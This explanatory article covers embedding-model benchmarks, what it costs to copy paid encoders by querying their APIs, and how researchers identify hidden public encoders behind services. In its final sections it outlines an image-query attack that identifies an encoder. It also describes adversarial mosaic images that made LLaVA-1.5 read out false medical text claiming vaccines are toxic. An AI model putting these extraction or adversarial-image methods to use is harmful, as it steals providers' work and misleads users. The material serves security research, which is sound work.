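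Paid encoders from Voyage AI and Google took the top three places in AIMultiple's *Embedding Benchmarks*, a consultancy's test of 29 encoders on legal, technical-support and health searches. Their average scores, based on the first three results of each search, were between 93.2 and 94.3 out of 100. They beat KaLM-Gemma3-12B, an open encoder that ranks second on the multilingual leaderboard. But the test used only three collections and the top scores were close to the maximum, so the differences may not carry over to other searches.

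Strong image encoders are free to download too, including SigLIP2 and DINOv3, which NVIDIA's researchers used as teachers. EmbeddingGemma 2 embeds text, images, audio and video in one space, and uses only 439 million parameters for text and images. It scored 60.2 on MIEB(lite), a set of image tasks, while the next-best model under a billion parameters scored 52.3. Schechter Vera and colleagues report that only two models scored higher, both with more than four billion parameters.

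### Weaknesses of the rankings

Some encoders were trained on the same tasks that MTEB tests. The open QZhou-Embedding averages 76.0 on the English tasks, higher than Qwen3-Embedding-8B, but only 48% of the tasks were new to it, compared with 95% for the Qwen model. Schechter Vera and colleagues exclude from their comparisons any model trained on more than a quarter of the test data, a rule that would probably exclude QZhou-Embedding.

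The same problem may exaggerate Harrier's lead over Google's paid encoder. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft's Bing team open-sources "Harrier" embedding model*, 78% of the multilingual tasks were new to Harrier and 99% were new to gemini-embedding-001. Hugging Face, which hosts the MTEB leaderboard, launched a search benchmark called RTEB in October 2025 to address this. According to *Introducing RTEB*, it combines public test sets with private ones to discourage overfitting.

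The ranking method also matters. The smaller Harrier encoder has a slightly higher multilingual average than Google's gemini-embedding-001, but it ranked tenth when Microsoft released it, while Google's encoder ranked fifth. The leaderboard uses a Borda count, which gives an encoder points on each task for every rival it beats, however small the margin. *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings Across Learning Tasks* (2026) warns that rankings depend critically on how the benchmark combines its scores.

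Even the wording of the test texts affects the results. In *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)*, Frank and Afli (2026) used a language model to paraphrase, lengthen, shorten or translate the texts. English scores fell by 8.4 points on average, or 4.6 without the translations, which are an unfair test for English-only encoders. NV-Embed-v2 dropped from first place to fourth. Frank and Afli tested only open encoders, so paid ones might do better or worse.

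### Why a free encoder usually beats a copy

A good free alternative already existed when Tamber and colleagues copied OpenAI's and Cohere's encoders. Their paper cites Arctic-Embed, an open encoder built on BERT base, which averaged 55.1 on MTEB's search tasks, compared with 55.4 for OpenAI's encoder and 55.0 for Cohere's.

The copies averaged 46.7 and 47.1 on a different set of search collections from MTEB's, so their scores aren't directly comparable with Arctic-Embed's 55.1. But each copy trailed its target by almost six points, while Arctic-Embed trailed OpenAI by 0.3 points on MTEB and beat Cohere by 0.1. For someone who just wanted a good search encoder, downloading Arctic-Embed for free was the better choice.

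A developer who needs a smaller encoder can also distill it from an open encoder instead of a paid API. This avoids per-query fees and rate limits, and lets the developer train on the open encoder's internal activations. Microsoft trained its two smaller Harrier models partly by distillation from larger encoders.

Google has distilled its paid embedding service and released the resulting model. It launched a preview of the service's model, Gemini Embedding 2, on 10 March 2026, according to *Which Embedding Model Should You Actually Use in 2026?* (2026), and published EmbeddingGemma 2 that October. Google trained EmbeddingGemma 2 in three stages, starting from its Gemma 4 language model. In the first two stages, EmbeddingGemma 2 learned almost entirely by matching Gemini Embedding 2's vectors, cut to 768 numbers, using a squared-distance loss much like an attacker's.

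Those two stages covered about 2.3 trillion tokens, some 3,400 times as many as Tamber and colleagues paid OpenAI to embed. At Google's price for text, embedding that many would cost about $460,000. This only roughly estimates an attacker's bill, because images and audio have different prices and an attacker pays only once for a repeated example.

The third stage suggests a limit to what copying can achieve. Schechter Vera and colleagues started with an intermediate version that scored 52.27 on a benchmark of images, videos and documents. Training it further to match the teacher's vectors raised the score only to 52.28, while the same number of steps with a contrastive loss on higher-quality, task-specific data raised it to 55.46.

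After a point, an attacker who wants a useful encoder might therefore do better to stop buying vectors and train on its own examples. That training moves the encoder's vectors away from the target's, which Google's researchers wanted because they were building an encoder with its own embedding space. An attacker who needs an interchangeable copy would have to avoid such training.

### Searching an existing index

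An unrelated open encoder, however good, can't search an index built with a paid service. Tamber and colleagues' copies could encode either queries or documents for an existing index. The table gives the copies' average nDCG@10 on BEIR with BERT large as the surrogate.

| Queries embedded by | Documents embedded by | Copy of Cohere | Copy of OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| API | API | 52.8 | 52.5 |
| Copy | API | 51.9 | 47.4 |
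| API | Copy | 47.3 | 49.7 |
| Copy | Copy | 47.1 | 46.7 |

The copy of Cohere's encoder worked best on queries, but the copy of OpenAI's worked better on documents. Using a copy to add documents to an index could save more money than using it for queries, since documents are usually much longer.

Using a copy for queries saves very little money, since a million ten-token queries cost $1.30 with OpenAI's large model. Tamber and colleagues point out that a local copy also answers faster and keeps the queries private, which may matter more to some companies than the price.

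A company could instead switch to another encoder and re-embed all its documents. Copying a service cost Tamber and colleagues between $145 and $286. At OpenAI's price, that would pay for embedding 1.1 to 2.2 billion tokens, or about 11 to 22 million passages of 100 tokens. A company with a smaller index could re-embed everything for less than a copy would cost, without losing any search quality to copying errors.

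Adding an adapter to an open encoder is a third option, though Chivukula and colleagues' adapters only partly reproduced Gemini's rankings. Training an adapter still requires some of the target's vectors, so it is a cheaper but less complete form of copying.

Voyage AI's customers don't need a copy or an adapter, because the open model voyage-4-nano shares an embedding space with the paid models (MongoDB, *The Voyage 4 Series Now Available*, 2026). It has 340 million parameters and an Apache 2.0 licence (Voyage AI, *voyage-4-nano*). It could also help an attacker copy voyage-4-large, because a surrogate that started from it would already produce embeddings in that shared space.

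### When a provider withdraws an encoder

Customers depend on the provider for as long as they use their index. Cohere's *Retirement of Embed v2.0 and Aya Expanse / Vision 8B* (2026) announced that requests to three older encoders would fail from 4 April 2026. Customers kept their stored vectors but could no longer embed new queries to search them. Cohere recommended newer encoders as replacements.

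In 2026, OpenAI emailed customers that it would withdraw text-embedding-3-small, then said the announcement was a mistake. Before the correction, developers in the forum thread *Open Sourcing text-embedding-3-small after deprecation* asked OpenAI to release the weights, because changing encoders would mean re-embedding their entire history. One argued that the risk of withdrawal would push developers towards open encoders.

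In another thread, *What is the retirement date for text-embedding-004 model?*, a Google customer wrote that they had received an email telling them to move to gemini-embedding-001 by the end of October 2025. Google's documentation still listed text-embedding-004 as stable, with no retirement date.

A copy of the encoder would let a customer keep searching an old index after the provider shuts the encoder down. The customer may already have the training data, since each stored document and its vector form a training example. But Cohere's API embeds queries and documents differently, at least in its v3 encoder, so a Cohere customer would also need to save some query vectors before the shutdown.

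Re-embedding is still simpler for most customers, and it gives them a newer encoder. A copy makes more sense for a customer with a very large index, or one who kept all the vectors but only some of the original texts.

### Private training data and ranking systems

The case for using an open encoder instead of copying one is weakest when the training data is private. A hospital group may have millions of scans, a satellite company its own images, and an online shop years of purchase records. An encoder trained on such data may have no open equivalent, and its vectors would give an attacker some of the benefit of data they can't obtain.

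The leaderboards mostly test general encoders, so they are little help in judging specialised ones. General encoders are also beginning to cover specialised fields. For example, EmbeddingGemma 2's last training stage included medical images and product photographs. The attacker also needs suitable queries. Images from another field sometimes work, but an attacker with no medical scans might struggle to copy an encoder that specialises in them.

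Someone who wants to manipulate a search engine also needs an encoder that scores text the same way as the search engine's, so a better one is of little use. Tamber and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use a copy to write passages that rank unfairly high for chosen queries, then publish them in the hope that the original encoder ranks them high too, but they did not test this.

It is hard to say how often anyone does these things for profit, because the published evidence comes from researchers' own experiments and a thief who used a copy privately would leave little for outsiders to find.

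### Identifying a public encoder instead of copying it

Sometimes the hidden encoder is already public. A company may download one, train a small classifier on its embeddings and sell access to the classifier without naming the encoder. An attacker who identifies the encoder can download it instead of copying it. *Pre-trained Encoder Inference* (Fu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack that identifies the encoder behind an image service, even if the service returns only labels.

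The attacker starts with a list of candidate encoders and ten ordinary photographs. For each candidate $f_i$ and photograph $x_{\mathrm{obj}}$, it begins with random noise and adjusts the pixels to find an image *x* that minimises:

$$\lVert f_i(x) - f_i(x_{\mathrm{obj}}) \rVert^2$$

The resulting image looks nothing like the photograph, but the candidate encoder gives the two similar vectors, which other encoders usually don't. The attacker makes five such images per photograph and sends all 50 to the service. If the service often gives an image the same label as its photograph, it probably uses that candidate.

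Fu and colleagues assume that the attacker can reach the candidates only through an API and so must estimate which way to change the pixels by trying small changes in random directions. This takes 100 steps of 200 queries for each image, or a million queries per candidate. They put the cost at no more than $100. An attacker who downloads a candidate can compute the direction exactly and pays only for computing.

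To identify the encoder behind a service, the attacker subtracts the candidates' average match rate from each candidate's rate and divides by the standard deviation. The attacker names an encoder only if exactly one score is above 1.7. With six candidates, this method identified the encoder in 16 of 18 services. It gave no answer for the other two, both on house numbers.

But a candidate can pass the 1.7 threshold with a single matching image. With six candidates, the highest possible score is 5/√6, or 2.04, and a candidate reaches it whenever the other five all tie below it. The test correctly identified CLIP as the encoder behind a food classification service because CLIP matched one image out of 50 and the other candidates matched none. With four candidates or fewer, no score can exceed 1.5, so the test could never identify an encoder. More test images and a fixed minimum match rate would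 make the method more reliable.

Fu and colleagues also tested the attack on six services that classified CIFAR10 images, after removing the correct encoder from the list of candidates. The attack wrongly identified another encoder for one of the six. An attacker could check a result by repeating the test with new photographs.

Knowing the encoder makes it much easier to copy the rest of the service. Fu and colleagues used services built on a public ResNet-50 to label 50,000 ImageNet photographs, then trained three kinds of copy on the labels.

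| Copy's accuracy (%) | CIFAR10 | SVHN | Food101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the correct encoder | 89.4 | 26.6 | 49.1 |
| Classifier on CLIP, a wrong guess | 72.9 | 7.4 | 24.0 |
| New ResNet-18 with no pre-training | 15.8 | 12.1 | 3.6 |

The comparison with CLIP is more informative than the one with the new network, because any attacker can start from some free encoder. The correct encoder gained between 16 and 25 points over CLIP.

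The attack also worked on LLaVA-1.5-13B, a model that answers questions about images. It correctly identified the model's encoder, a version of CLIP, from seven candidates, with a score of 1.88. Because that encoder is public, Fu and colleagues could then compute images that looked like harmless mosaics to people but had embeddings close to that of a picture of false medical text. When they asked LLaVA to read the text in one of these images, it replied that vaccines are toxic.

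These services all used the public encoder unchanged. A company that trained the encoder further on its own data would change the embeddings, which might defeat the attack.

An embedding service that secretly resold a public encoder would be easier to expose, because it returns the vectors themselves. An attacker could embed a few texts with the service and with each candidate encoder, then look for identical vectors. If the provider had rotated its vectors, the similarities between the texts would still match.
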